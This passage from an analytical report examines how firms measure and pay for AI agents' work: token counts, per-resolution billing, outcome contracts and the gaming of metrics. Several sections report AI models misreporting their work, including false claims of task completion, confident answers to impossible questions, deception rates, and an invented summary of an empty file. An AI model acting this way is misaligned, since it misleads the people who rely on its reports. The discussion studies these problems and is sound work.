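On 1 September, two Meta executives, Maher Saba and Santosh Janardhan, wrote to engineers that the company would not use token counts or AI adoption dashboards to assess their impact. The memo said managers should instead consider the quality, speed and difficulty of the work. It also said that 93% of Meta's code changes were made with help from agents. When AI use is that common, knowing that an engineer uses it is almost no help in comparing them with colleagues, so Meta gave up little by dropping the measure.

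Pearl reports that some Meta staff told Wired they were relieved. But Meta was also encouraging, though not requiring, them to try Hatch, an in-house agent that uses more tokens than ordinary chatbots and coding tools. Amazon's October guidelines also dropped the emphasis on counts while keeping AI central to the job. Employees who padded their token counts because they feared looking resistant to AI may still fear this after a ranking closes.

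### How a cap can distort work

A cap stops the largest totals from growing, but it restricts heavy users whether or not their work is productive. Suppose one engineer uses $3,000 of tokens a month on valuable work and another uses $1,400, of which $1,000 is padding. A $1,500 cap halves the first engineer's use without reducing the second's. At JetBrains, token use followed output most closely among the heaviest third of users.

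Caps work better against people who pad their usage for status, which produces the huge totals, than against people who pad it out of fear. Someone who only wants to look average will usually be well below the limit, and a cap can even give that person a new number to aim for. Salesforce's minimums totaled $170 and its monthly limits $420, so staff could infer what range of spending would raise no questions. Employees could exceed the limits by pressing a button, and some parts of the company later removed the limits.

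An engineer near a strict token cap also has a reason to do by hand what an agent could do more cheaply. If an hour of the engineer's time costs $80, spending that hour to save $20 of tokens loses the company $60, but the token bill shows only the $20 saving.

Division budgets like Microsoft's are more flexible, because a manager can let one engineer use far more than another. The manager then has to judge whose work deserves more, and may favour people who use little. Although the budget measures only tokens, Parikh told staff that Microsoft wanted "more impact per token" and not fewer tokens, as TechRadar's *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* reported.

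Shopify instead limits sudden increases in spending. If someone's spending jumps within a day, the company can cut off their access until they confirm the increase was deliberate. Thawar said this had caught runaway agents and exposed faults in Shopify's systems. The limit lets an engineer with a large, useful job continue after a brief interruption, but it would miss an employee who padded their usage by the same modest amount every day.

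## Counts of completed tasks in deployed agents

Some companies that gave up on token counts now count finished work. Amazon switched to "normalized deployments", and Salesforce, which sells software for sales and customer service teams, invented a unit for the tasks its agents complete. These counts can be close to or far from a measure of outcomes, depending on who declares a task complete, what happens to the failures, and whether anyone checks the work later.

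### Salesforce's agentic work units

Salesforce's agents had already delivered 2.4 billion agentic work units when the company introduced the metric in February 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce's Agentic Work Unit* (2026). By April, Salesforce was promoting the unit as a replacement for token counts, which it regards as a vanity metric, according to Axios' *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* (2026).

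Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* defines a unit as "one discrete task accomplished by an AI agent". Its examples are much smaller than what most people would call a task: a prompt processed, a reasoning chain completed or a tool invoked. The four-turn login fix made five tool calls, so it would earn at least five units, even if customers still couldn't log in. A forty-turn run on the same bug would earn many more. Salesforce counts the units, and its definition includes no deduction for failures and no later check. The units therefore measure activity, as turns and tool calls do.

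Salesforce expects the number of units to grow faster than the number of tokens, and takes this to mean that agents are doing more work for less money. But an agent that split one database query into ten, all requested in the same turn, would also increase the number of units per token.

The total also mixes different kinds of work. Customer service agents produced 232 million of the 1.6 billion units in the first quarter of Salesforce's fiscal year, or about 15%. The fastest growth was in the AI features of Slack, the company's workplace chat program.

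On 2 December 2026, Salesforce reported 7.2 billion tasks for its third quarter, against a restated 4 billion for an earlier period, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*, identifies the earlier period as the previous quarter and adds that the results left out the separate revenue figure for Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, although that figure had been rising. Investors could see that activity had grown by 80% but not whether buyers were paying more for it. Revenue shows that customers thought the agents were worth the price, though it doesn't prove that the outcomes were good.

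### Contained, assumed and confirmed

In customer service, the firm that deploys an agent may pay for each completed task, or "resolution", a term that can mean three different things.

- **Containment** means that the conversation ended without reaching a human.
- **An assumed resolution** means that the agent gave an answer and the customer stopped replying.
- **A confirmed resolution** means that the customer said the answer had worked.

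Suppose a customer asks for a refund, the agent links to the wrong form, and the customer closes the window. The conversation counts as contained and as an assumed resolution, but the customer has no refund. If the agent had only asked for an order number before the customer left, the conversation would still count as contained, but not as an assumed resolution.

Intercom charges $0.99 for each confirmed or assumed resolution by its agent, Fin. It does not charge when the customer leaves after a clarifying question, or when Fin detects frustration and passes the conversation to a human. But if a frustrated customer leaves after an answer, Intercom counts that as an assumed resolution. Intercom also charges for a conversation that reaches a human if Fin completed a procedure that the buyer set up to end in a handoff.

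A buyer posting as bosbeest complained in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* that Intercom billed conversations as assumed resolutions even when colleagues had corrected Fin's wrong answers before the customer could ask for a person. Intercom had told buyers at an event in May 2025 that a reply from staff would cancel the charge, but it withdrew that statement in a reply to bosbeest (2025), in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. The charge depends on whether the customer asks for more help, and a customer who has just received the right answer from a human has no reason to ask.

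Intercom also promises on its help page not to charge if a customer explicitly asks for a human at any point. An exception further down the page applies when the buyer has set Fin to collect information before a handoff. If the customer asks for a person but then stops replying, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

Zendesk has a stricter rule for customers who stop replying. After 72 hours without a follow-up, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent met the request. Zendesk charges for conversations that pass, which it calls verified resolutions, but not for those that fail, which it calls contained resolutions.

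Salesforce charges $2 per resolution for its Help Agent. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* quotes the definition of a resolution from Prasad Raje, a Salesforce executive. The session must have at least two turns, and the customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative. The session must also end without a request for a human, unless the final feedback is explicitly positive. If the customer says nothing more, the session counts as resolved after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on a call.

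This is hard to reconcile with Salesforce's launch statement, which promised no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor. Raje replied that Salesforce can't see why a customer closes a tab or what they do next. The buyer therefore still pays when a customer leaves unhappy without complaining.

In *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, Sierra describes charging for outcomes it agrees with each buyer in advance, such as a resolved conversation, a sale or a customer persuaded not to cancel. It usually doesn't charge if the conversation goes unresolved or is passed to a human. Negotiated criteria can suit a buyer better than a standard rule, but they prevent outsiders from comparing success rates across Sierra's agents. Charging when a customer doesn't cancel also creates an incentive to make cancelling difficult.

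| Agent | Who or what declares a resolution | If the customer goes silent after an answer | If the customer comes back later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom Fin | The customer, or the customer's silence | Buyer pays | Intercom removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation |
| Zendesk | A language model | Buyer pays if the model approves | A follow-up within 72 hours prevents the charge |
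| Salesforce Help Agent | Fixed rules about the session | Buyer pays | The rules look only at the original session |
| Sierra | Criteria agreed with the buyer | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

### One agent with several success rates

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations. In 300 the customer confirms a fix, in another 300 the customer leaves without replying to the agent's answer, and in the other 400 the customer reaches a human.

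| Rule | Resolutions | Rate | Bill at $0.99 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed only | 300 | 30% | $297 |
| Confirmed and assumed | 600 | 60% | $594 |

The true rate is probably in between. Many people close a chat as soon as they have their answer, so counting only confirmed fixes would undercount the problems the agent solved. If 200 of the 300 silent customers got what they needed, the agent solved 50% of the problems, and the $594 bill comes to $1.19 per solved problem. If only 50 did, it solved 35% at $1.70 each. The buyer can't tell from the bill which case is true.

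Published resolution rates often include cases where the customer stopped replying. Intercom reports an average resolution rate of 67% for Fin, which counts both these cases and resolutions that customers confirmed. One buyer in the bosbeest thread recalled raising confirmed resolutions from 15% to almost 30% after Fin learned from past conversations. This is a single recollection, but it suggests that confirmed rates can be far below the published average.

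Salesforce advertises that Agentforce has handled 4.3 million inquiries on the company's help site and resolved 70% of them. In an article about its support metrics, Salesforce defines a resolution on that site as an interaction that "concluded without a handoff to a human", so the 70% measures containment. Salesforce tracks customer-confirmed resolutions separately but doesn't give that rate in the launch statement.

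A rate can also rise because the provider redefines it. Until May 2026, Zendesk divided verified resolutions by all conversations. It now adds contained resolutions to the verified ones before dividing, according to its *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). If its language model verified 450 of the 600 conversations in the example that never reached a human, the published rate would rise from 45% to 60% with no change in the agent. The bill would stay the same, because Zendesk still charges only for verified resolutions.

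Zendesk warned buyers about the increase and recalculated up to two years of past results under the new definitions, which keeps the trend on the dashboard consistent. But a manager who had reported 45% to the board in April would have to explain why the dashboard now shows a different figure for the same period. Zendesk (2026) kept the old statuses in data exports for only six months. Gupta calls this risk "definition drift" and recommends attaching a version number to the definition behind every charge.

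### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the best-known claim about how much customer service work an AI agent has completed. In February 2024, it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said this equaled the work of 700 full-time staff. It also said that customers were resolving their issues in under two minutes instead of eleven, that they were as satisfied as with human staff, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%.

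The staffing figure is difficult to reconstruct. Dividing 2.3 million chats among 700 people gives each about 3,300 a month, or one every three minutes of a 160-hour month. People could keep that pace only if they handled several chats at once or the chats were much easier than average. The drop in repeat inquiries is better evidence that the assistant helped people, because it depends on what customers did afterwards, though repeat inquiries also fall when customers give up.

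In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human staff again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff. That figure had risen by a fifth over a period in which Siemiatkowski acknowledged a loss of quality.

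### Stopping early and claiming success

A count of completed tasks rewards an agent for finishing quickly, or seeming to, whereas a token count rewards it for continuing to work. Suppose a provider earns $0.99 per resolution, can give either a quick answer or a more thorough one, and knows that half of the customers it fails to help will leave silently.

| | Quick answer | Thorough answer |
|---|---|---|
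| Token cost per conversation | $0.05 | $0.20 |
| Problems solved | 60% | 80% |
| Conversations the provider can bill | 80% | 90% |
| Provider's margin per conversation | $0.74 | $0.69 |
| Margin if it could bill only for solved problems | $0.54 | $0.59 |

The thorough answer solves a third more problems, but the provider earns five cents less from it. If it could bill only for solved problems, it would earn five cents more. In general, better work pays for itself only if

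p(1 − s)Δ > c

Here p is the price of a resolution, Δ the increase in the share of problems solved, c the extra cost and s the share of unhelped customers who leave silently. With these prices, the provider has a reason to do the better work only if s is below about 24%. A provider that expects to lose the contract over poor answers may still do the better work.

Making it harder to reach a human has a similar effect. If 100 of the 400 customers who reached a human in the earlier example gave up instead, the resolution rate would rise to 70% and the bill to $693, although the agent had helped no more customers. Salesforce's *Help Agent* reports that the company is aiming for an 80% resolution rate on its help site by the end of 2026. It also reports that customers who need a support engineer now reach one 22% faster, which suggests that Salesforce isn't pursuing the target by making its staff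 harder to reach.

Paying per resolution removes the reward for padding a task with extra actions. On Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026), a resolution costs 400 credits, the same as 20 standard actions, and the buyer pays no more if the agent takes 30 actions.

An agent can also raise a completion count by reporting success when it has failed. In Xu and colleagues' small test on hard bugs, the simulated employees told to save money approved 18 wrong fixes, while 23 fixes passed the outside tests. If they also approved all 23 good fixes, the count of approved fixes would be 41, and 44% of those would be wrong.

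When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test in which it removed the images from questions about charts, which made the questions impossible to answer. Its older model o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In a sample representing ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI classed 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. Both models are now old, and the deception figures cover more than false claims of completion. Still, the contrast between the two tests suggests that such claims are most common when a task can't be done, which is also when an honest agent would report fewer completed tasks.

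In tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of an empty file. This was a false report of the same kind, and training on self-reported success could make such reports more common. None of these tests changed how much a provider earned per completed task, so they can't show that pricing causes false reports.

### Return windows, ratings and disputes

Providers can reply that they already check for failures after the conversation ends. Zendesk advertises two layers of validation and a 72-hour window, and promises that buyers never pay for abandoned chats or twice for the same issue within that window. Intercom removes a charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period.

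The benefit of a return window depends on how customers come back. Suppose the agent failed 100 of the 300 silent customers in the example. Thirty return to the same chat, thirty telephone or start a new chat, and forty give up. A rule like Intercom's would remove 30 charges and leave 70, so the buyer would still pay $69 for conversations in which the agent failed. Zendesk's rules before May 2026, set out in *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, treated one person's visits through different channels as separate interactions. If a customer got a wrong answer by chat and then wrote an email, the chat could have counted as a success and the email as a new request.

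Some failures also take longer than 72 hours to appear. An agent might tell a customer that a refund will arrive within five working days without having issued it. The customer thanks the agent, which makes this a confirmed resolution, and finds out a week later that the refund isn't coming. Zendesk's language model would probably approve the conversation too, because it evaluates the text, which looks fine. The model is better at catching answers that don't address the question. Zendesk gives up revenue each time the model catches one, but it also chooses the model and earns more when the model approves a conversation.

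Customer ratings provide information that a transcript can't, but only from the customers who leave them. Salesforce reports a satisfaction score of 4.7 for its help site, but someone who closed the tab in frustration probably didn't leave a rating. An agent may also influence who gets asked by sharing the rating link less often with angry customers.

Buyers can now inspect the individual conversations behind a bill. Intercom lists them in its dashboard, and Zendesk (2026) added a similar table in May. If a buyer disputes a charge, Salesforce offers a report with full transcripts so both sides can confirm it applied the rules correctly. This would reveal a miscounted session, but the buyer can't contest the charge for a customer who left unhappy without saying so, because the rules allow it. Checking could also cost more than it saves. Reading the 300 silent conversations at two minutes each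 would take ten hours, which would cost $300 at $30 an hour. The buyer would save $297 if every one of them turned out to be a failure.

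## What measuring agents by outcomes requires

The website's owner wants the login bug fixed permanently. To pay or rank anyone by that outcome, the owner has to decide what counts as fixed, check that the fix qualifies, wait to see whether it lasts, and compare the result with what would have happened anyway. Each step costs money, and skipping one usually makes the agent look better than it is.

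### From tasks marked complete to lasting fixes

Success has to be defined before the work starts. Otherwise, whoever reports on the run can pick a definition that it happens to meet. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes a written contract that covers the request, the agent's authority, the acceptable outcomes, the required evidence, the grading method and the limits on the run. Several outcomes can be acceptable, including declining the task for a good reason or passing it to a person. For the login bug, the owner might accept a fix that lets customers in without breaking anything else, evidence that the fault is in a server setting, or a handover that lists the causes the agent has ruled out.

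Anyone who gains when work passes a check must not control that check. *TokenBank* (2026) points out that a contract can state a quality requirement without specifying how to verify it. For the login bug, someone other than the provider and the supervising employee should write the tests and keep them where the agent can't edit them.

To see the other requirements, suppose the owner gives an agent 100 bugs in a month. Ten runs crash or reach a spending limit. In ten more, an engineer steps in and writes the fix. The dashboard leaves out the first ten and credits the agent with the other 90, including the ten the engineer fixed.

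| What counts as a success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finished runs with a fix, whoever wrote it | 90 of 90 | 100% |
| The same, with abandoned runs included in the total | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| Fixes written by the agent | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Fixes that also pass the outside tests | 68 of 100 | 68% |
| Fixes still working after 30 days | 63 of 100 | 63% |
| Lasting fixes beyond what would have happened anyway | 55 of 100 | 55% |

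An agent's success rate should count every attempt, including runs that crashed, because the owner paid for those tokens too. When an engineer rescues a run, the customer gets a good result but the agent has failed, so rescues need their own category.

The right delay depends on how long failures take to appear. Thirty days would catch a fix that another engineer soon has to undo, but not a fault that affects only the end-of-year accounts. A longer delay also makes the provider wait longer for payment. The owner could pay part of the price at once and the rest after the delay. Safelite similarly tied pay to quality by making its installers redo faulty windscreens unpaid.

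The last row assumes that eight of 100 similar bugs went away without anyone working on them, perhaps because a scheduled update removed the cause. That baseline is suitable for deciding whether to use an agent or leave the bugs alone. If the alternative is a cheaper agent that would produce 50 lasting fixes, the better agent adds only 13. Assigning bugs at random is the safest way to get a baseline, since otherwise one agent may receive easier bugs.

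Finally, the cost has to include people's time. Say the tokens cost $300, or $3.33 for each of the 90 fixes on the dashboard. At $80 an hour, 15 minutes of supervision per bug adds $2,000, and 10 minutes of review for each of the agent's 80 fixes adds about $1,070. Spending two hours to repair each of the five fixes that later failed adds another $800. The total is about $4,170, of which tokens make up only 7%. That comes to $76 for each of the 55 additional lasting fixes, which may still be cheap but is 23 times the dashboard's figure.

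Some drawbacks of using agents, such as added mental load, are harder to express in money. In the JetBrains survey, Agarwal and colleagues found that 31% of technical staff who used coding agents said the agents increased their mental load, while 51% said the agents reduced it. These ratings had almost no relation to the hours respondents said they had saved.

### How many tasks a comparison takes

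Even a perfectly defined outcome is partly luck, because an agent that succeeds three times in four will sometimes fail several tasks in a row. The number of tasks needed in each group to tell two success rates apart is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that is. For rates of 75% and 70%, n is 7.84 × 0.3975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,250.

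| True success rates | Tasks needed per group | Time at 20 tasks a week |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 50% | 55 | 3 weeks |
| 75% and 65% | 330 | 16 weeks |
| 75% and 70% | 1,250 | 62 weeks |

An engineer who supervises 20 tasks a week would need more than a year to show a five-point advantage over a colleague, and by then both would probably have switched models. Most teams therefore can't rank individuals this way, and if they try, the ranking will mostly reflect luck. Suppose ten engineers all have a true success rate of 75% and each handles 50 tasks. On average, the highest score will be about 84% and the lowest about 66%.

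Rare failures are even harder to measure. Distinguishing a 5% rate of reversed fixes from a 4% rate takes about 6,700 tasks per group, though a reversed fix may do more damage than an ordinary failure.

Comparing agents is easier than comparing people, because two agents can attempt the same bugs. If their overall success rates differ by five percentage points and they get different results on only 15% of the bugs, about 470 bugs are enough to detect the difference. A firm can also pool tasks across a department to choose between two agents, as long as it doesn't then use the same data to rank the staff.

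### Inspecting only some of the work

The person who checks an outcome may cost more than the agent that produced it. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* describes a contract in which the customer starts with a cheap check and pays for a better one only after certain results. The customer announces in advance which results will lead to the better check and how much the provider will earn for each final result. The provider then chooses a model, and the customer cannot see which one.

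The researchers calculated an example using answers by three OpenAI models to 805 prompts from a public benchmark. The free check was whether an answer had at least 250 characters. The expensive check, at $0.30, compared the answer with one from GPT-4, and the researchers assumed that a winning answer was worth $2. Under the best contract, only short answers get the expensive check, and the provider earns $0.47 for each one that wins. The provider earns $0.03 for every long answer, without the expensive check. These terms make it most profitable for the provider to use GPT-4o, the best and most expensive of the three models.

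Only 11% of GPT-4o's answers are short, so inspection costs the customer an average of about 3 cents per answer instead of 30. Payments to the provider average about 5 cents. The customer nets about $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt. When the researchers drew new samples of the prompts, the adaptive contract was strictly better in about 90% of them, with gains mostly between 1.5% and 21%.

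The contract works only if the provider can't change the result of the cheap check. In the model, the provider chooses among three sets of answers and can't edit them, but a real provider could tell GPT-4o to keep its answers short. If those answers won as often as its short answers do now, the provider would receive about 22 cents per answer instead of 5. The customer would also pay for an inspection every time, and would gain only about 40 cents. A better cheap check for the login bug would be a few tests that the agent can pass only by fixing something.

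The researchers' second example concerns software repair. They took the success rates of six OpenAI models on SWE-bench, which ranged from 26% to GPT-5's 65%, and designed contracts to make the provider use GPT-5. The customer runs two tests and then decides whether to run a larger set. If further tests are cheap, the customer should run them when both initial tests pass. If they cost more, the customer should run them only when both fail. GPT-5 fails both about 12% of the time and passes both about 42% of the time. If further tests are very expensive, the customer should never run them. At one assumed price per test, the best design was three initial tests and a further 17.

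Twenty tests are far too few to tell GPT-5 from GPT-5 mini, which had a success rate of 60%. But the contract can work without identifying the model, as long as using the better model raises the provider's pay on average by enough to cover the extra cost. Noisier results make the contract more expensive, because the provider needs a larger reward when the results depend less on its choice of model. The theory also assumes that the provider is indifferent to risk, which a small company may not be.

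A customer can save money by inspecting fewer answers at random and paying more for each good one found. Inspecting 1% of answers and paying $100 for a good one, instead of inspecting 10% and paying $10, keeps the provider's average pay the same and cuts inspection costs by 90%. But the same reasoning then favours inspecting 0.1% and paying $1,000, and so on without limit, which turns the contract into a lottery with an enormous prize. The researchers avoid this by requiring that inspection can only lower the payment, or by not letting the customer commit to an inspection rate in advance. In a small invented example, random inspection under these rules cut the customer's total cost by only 3% to 4%.

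### When the customer can leave at any time

An adaptive contract is designed for a fixed job, but many customers can cancel at any time. As described earlier, Velasevic and colleagues showed that this can make both payment for each success and payment for a perfect record fail. Their alternative, an anytime contract, pays a fixed prize when the customer leaves if the results so far are at least as likely to have come from the promised model as from a cheaper one.

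The contract's calibration uses results for two Claude models on 50 software bugs. Opus 4.1 solved 61% at $27.03 per task, and Sonnet 3.7 solved 50% at $8.05. The contract's running score starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.50 ÷ 0.61, or 0.82, and each failure by 0.50 ÷ 0.39, or 1.28. The provider earns the prize if the score is 1 or less when the customer leaves, which requires success on about 56% of the tasks.

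If the customer always left after one task, the provider would spend an extra $18.98 on Opus to raise its chance of the prize from 50% to 61%, so the prize would have to be at least $18.98 ÷ 0.11, or about $173, to justify the extra cost. If the customer always stayed for exactly 25 tasks, the provider would need 14 successes. Opus would reach that 77% of the time and Sonnet 35%. Opus would cost about $475 more over the 25 tasks, so the prize would have to be at least about $1,130.

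An anytime contract must work for any rule the customer uses to decide when to leave, including the one worst for the provider's incentives. The prize must be large enough for that case, and the markup over a contract with a known end date grows with the maximum length. In its simplest form, the contract also pays the same prize no matter when the customer leaves. A customer who could stay for up to 25 tasks but left after a single success would owe at least $1,130 for one fix. Velasevic and colleagues chose this form because it minimises the largest possible payment. Another version minimises expected pay and varies the payment with the results, but it is harder to compute.

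Over 25 tasks, an honest provider that used Opus every time would still go unpaid 23% of the time. The contract can be only slightly more lenient in this case. If the provider could fail the first task and still earn the prize, it would have no reason to use Opus for a customer who left right after that task.

The customer may not know how well the cheaper model performs, so Velasevic and colleagues also designed a score that uses only the results and a promised success rate. If the provider keeps its promise, the chance of wrongly withholding payment stays below a chosen limit, however long the customer stays. But setting the size of the prize still requires knowing both models' costs and success rates. The success rates are uncertain even in the researchers' own example. It has only 50 tasks, so the 11-point gap between the models has a standard error of about 10 points if the two sets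 of results are treated as independent.

The cost of the incentive depends heavily on which models the provider could substitute. The smallest effective reward on a single task falls from $173 to about $8 when the choice is between Sonnet 4.5, which solved 72% of tasks at $9.28 each, and a version of Sonnet 3.7 that solved 54% at $7.78. The customer would have to add a fixed fee, since $8 doesn't cover the provider's costs. Outcome contracts are most practical when the better model solves many more tasks and costs only a little more.

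### Fines for approving bad work

Paying for outcomes can also encourage the person who checks the agent's work to approve it too readily. Xu and colleagues address this with a scheme called OutcomeShare. The provider and the employee each receive a share of the value of verified work, and an employee who approves a defect may have to pay a fine. The rule for the fine is

audit probability × fine = damage from the defect

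If a bad fix does $1,000 of damage and the firm audits 10% of approvals, a $10,000 fine makes the employee lose as much from a defect, on average, as the firm does. Suppose a careful check takes $30 of the employee's time and lowers the chance of a defect from 10% to 4%. The check is worth doing because it prevents $60 of expected damage. It also saves the employee $60 in expected fines, whereas without a fine the employee would gain nothing from checking.

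The proof assumes the employee is indifferent to risk, the audit rate is fixed and the firm can collect the money. None of these assumptions is realistic for an ordinary employee. In the simulation, staff earn $2,400 a week, so one mistake could cost more than four weeks' pay. Auditing every approval would reduce the fine to $1,000, but the firm would have to pay for all the checking it had hoped to avoid. A large provider could bear such a penalty more easily because it can spread the risk over many customers.

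The fine can also make employees too cautious. Suppose a correct fix is worth $1,000 to the firm and a wrong one does $1,000 of damage. The firm would want to use any fix that is more likely right than wrong. But an employee who gets a $100 bonus for a correct fix and a $1,000 fine for a wrong one would approve only fixes with at least a 91% chance of being right. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof may not hold when checking also affects the employee's bonus.

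Their simulated accounts show the same trade-off.

| Supervision and payment | Correct fixes delivered per week | Wrong fixes delivered per week | Firm's weekly profit | Employee's weekly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-max, paid by the token | 9.8 | 15.6 | −$5,429 | $2,400 |
| Outcome-max, paid by the token | 38.3 | 61.3 | −$14,746 | $2,400 |
| Outcome-max with OutcomeShare | 19.4 | 2.9 | $275 | $3,443 |

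The outcome-max firm without fines loses the most because its employees do more work and deliver all of it, right or wrong. OutcomeShare holds back 95% of the wrong fixes, but also half of the correct ones. The provider gains too, with revenue of $535 a week instead of $2 or $3. But the firm's $275 profit is uncertain because the interval around it includes losses. It also depends on an assumed value for each task and an invented signal of how likely each fix is to be right.

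In a separate test, Xu and colleagues told simulated employees about the fine without collecting any money. The share of attempts that ended in an approved defect fell from 15.5% to 2.9%, but the share that ended in an approved correct fix also fell, from 36.5% to 12.4%. Larger fines did not consistently produce better results. Nobody has tried the scheme on real employees.

### How people game outcomes

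Outcomes also become targets once pay depends on them. The easiest way to raise a success rate is to choose easy cases. Suppose an agent fixes 90% of 50 easy bugs and 40% of 50 hard ones, which is 65 of 100 bugs, or 65%. If its operator declines 40 of the hard bugs, the agent fixes 49 of the remaining 60, and its success rate rises to 82% even though it fixes 16 fewer bugs. Random assignment prevents this, as does counting every declined task.

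An operator can also narrow the definition of the outcome. "Customers can log in" might become "the login tests pass", and later "the tests for the main login page pass". Or it can shift the harm to others. An agent could stop the login errors by removing a security check, and leave another team to deal with a break-in months later. At the company that set out to double its pull requests, reviewers did much of the extra work.

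The best field evidence comes from people. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, an American programme for the unemployed, states gave training centres awards based on trainees' employment and earnings at or shortly after the end of training. The centres had some control over when a trainee officially finished. Courty and Marschke (2004) found in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* that centres timed their reports to maximise their awards, and that this hurt the programme's true goal. A team with a quarterly target could similarly leave an agent's failed tasks open until the next quarter.

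The awards also depended on what trainees earned afterwards, not on how much the training had added to their earnings. *The Impact of Performance Incentives on Providing Job Training to the Poor* (1993) warned that centres might therefore replace people who were hard to train with those who could easily find well-paid work. The states adjusted their standards for some factors outside a centre's control, but no adjustment can account for everything the staff know about an applicant.

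Gaming is hard to observe directly, but *A General Test of Gaming*, by Courty and Marschke, describes a practical way to detect it. The test compares how closely a measure follows the organisation's true goal before and after the measure begins to affect awards. A weaker link afterwards suggests gaming, and Courty and Marschke found evidence of this in data from a public sector organisation. A firm that uses a support agent could run the same test. Suppose that, before the provider's pay depends on resolutions, 10% of customers whose queries are marked "resolved" contact the firm again within a month, compared with 40% of the rest. If the first figure rises to 25% after the pay changes and the second stays the same, a "resolved" query has become a weaker sign that the customer was helped. To make this comparison, the firm has to start collecting data before it changes the contract.

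Public services have had mixed results with outcome contracts. Koning and Heinrich (2013) report some evidence that these contracts raise measured performance, but often with distortions. Some governments returned to fixed payments or took the work back from private providers. These cases involve people and organisations rather than AI agents, but they are relevant because people and organisations are also involved in most decisions about which tasks an agent gets and how its operator reports the results.

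### Whether outcomes should replace activity

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue for a broad move to outcome pay, because neither token prices nor subscriptions give the provider enough reason to care about the result. They cite Amazon guidance that encourages firms to pay an AI recruiter one amount per candidate successfully screened and another per successful hire. The screening payment shows how easily outcome pay can end up rewarding activity, because an agent can screen many candidates without improving the firm's choice.

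Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen don't expect the market to adopt outcome-based contracts automatically. If providers compete mainly on performance, customers may keep paying for computing. If a few providers dominate, only the largest buyers may be able to negotiate outcome terms. The researchers also accept that evaluation is noisy and costly, which is why they favour adaptive checks.

The opposing view is that much valuable work can't be written into a contract in advance. When JetBrains asked staff what kind of value their week's work with coding agents had created, 59% named experiments and learning that had not yet brought tangible value. A firm that paid only for finished fixes would discourage this work, much as Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts for any unmeasured part of a job. Agarwal and colleagues know of no validated measure that traces the value of agents' work from what a team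 ships to how the business improves. They recommend using token counts, if at all, only to account for resources, and judging the work by evidence about tasks and outcomes.

The two sides disagree more about how much work anyone can specify and check at a reasonable price than about tokens. Paying for outcomes suits fixing a login bug, where a hidden test can settle most disputes. For open-ended research, a sensible arrangement is to pay for the computing, set a spending limit, and have someone who understands the work judge whether it was worthwhile. That person can be biased or lazy, but can also give credit for a useful negative result that a count of fixes would leave out.

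### What activity counts are still good for

Token counts are still the natural evidence for usage-based billing, and they help with planning. Agarwal and colleagues found that rankings of engineers by five-week spending were quite consistent (estimated reliability 0.87), while rankings from two single weeks correlated at only 0.4 to 0.6. A manager can therefore use several weeks of data to predict who will need the largest budget, then revise budgets when a new model arrives.

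Activity counts can also help find faults. In weeks when JetBrains engineers used more tokens than their commits predicted, 31% of their calls came from sessions longer than two hours, compared with 18% in their other weeks. The firm could try shorter sessions or better caching before it restricts anyone's use. It could then judge the result by whether the bill falls rather than by the token count.

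Adoption needs a different measure, one that covers both how many people use agents and how often. When Steve Yegge, a veteran programmer, called AI adoption at Google shallow, Google replied that 40,000 of its staff used agents every week. Yegge answered with a threshold of four million tokens a day. Agarwal and colleagues point out that both sides could be right, because a company can have many light users and few heavy ones. They suggest reporting the number of weekly users together with the share of engineers who use agents on most working days. Neither figure rises just because a new model uses more tokens.

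Their main proposal is to record which issue or task each session served. A firm could then compare spending on similar tasks and follow each task to its result, such as a lasting fix, a product improvement or a decision informed by a prototype. For the login bug, the record would link the four turns and 26,000 input tokens to the bug report, and later show whether anyone had to reopen it. Ruling out a bad design would also be recorded as a result, even if the session produced no commit.

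Such records would take some work to build. Only 35% of the JetBrains commits in the study mentioned an issue, and exploratory work often starts before anyone has opened one. Engineers could also attribute wasteful sessions to important tasks if the records affected their pay. Before using the records to judge anyone, a firm could have a colleague check whether a random sample of sessions served the tasks they were attributed to.
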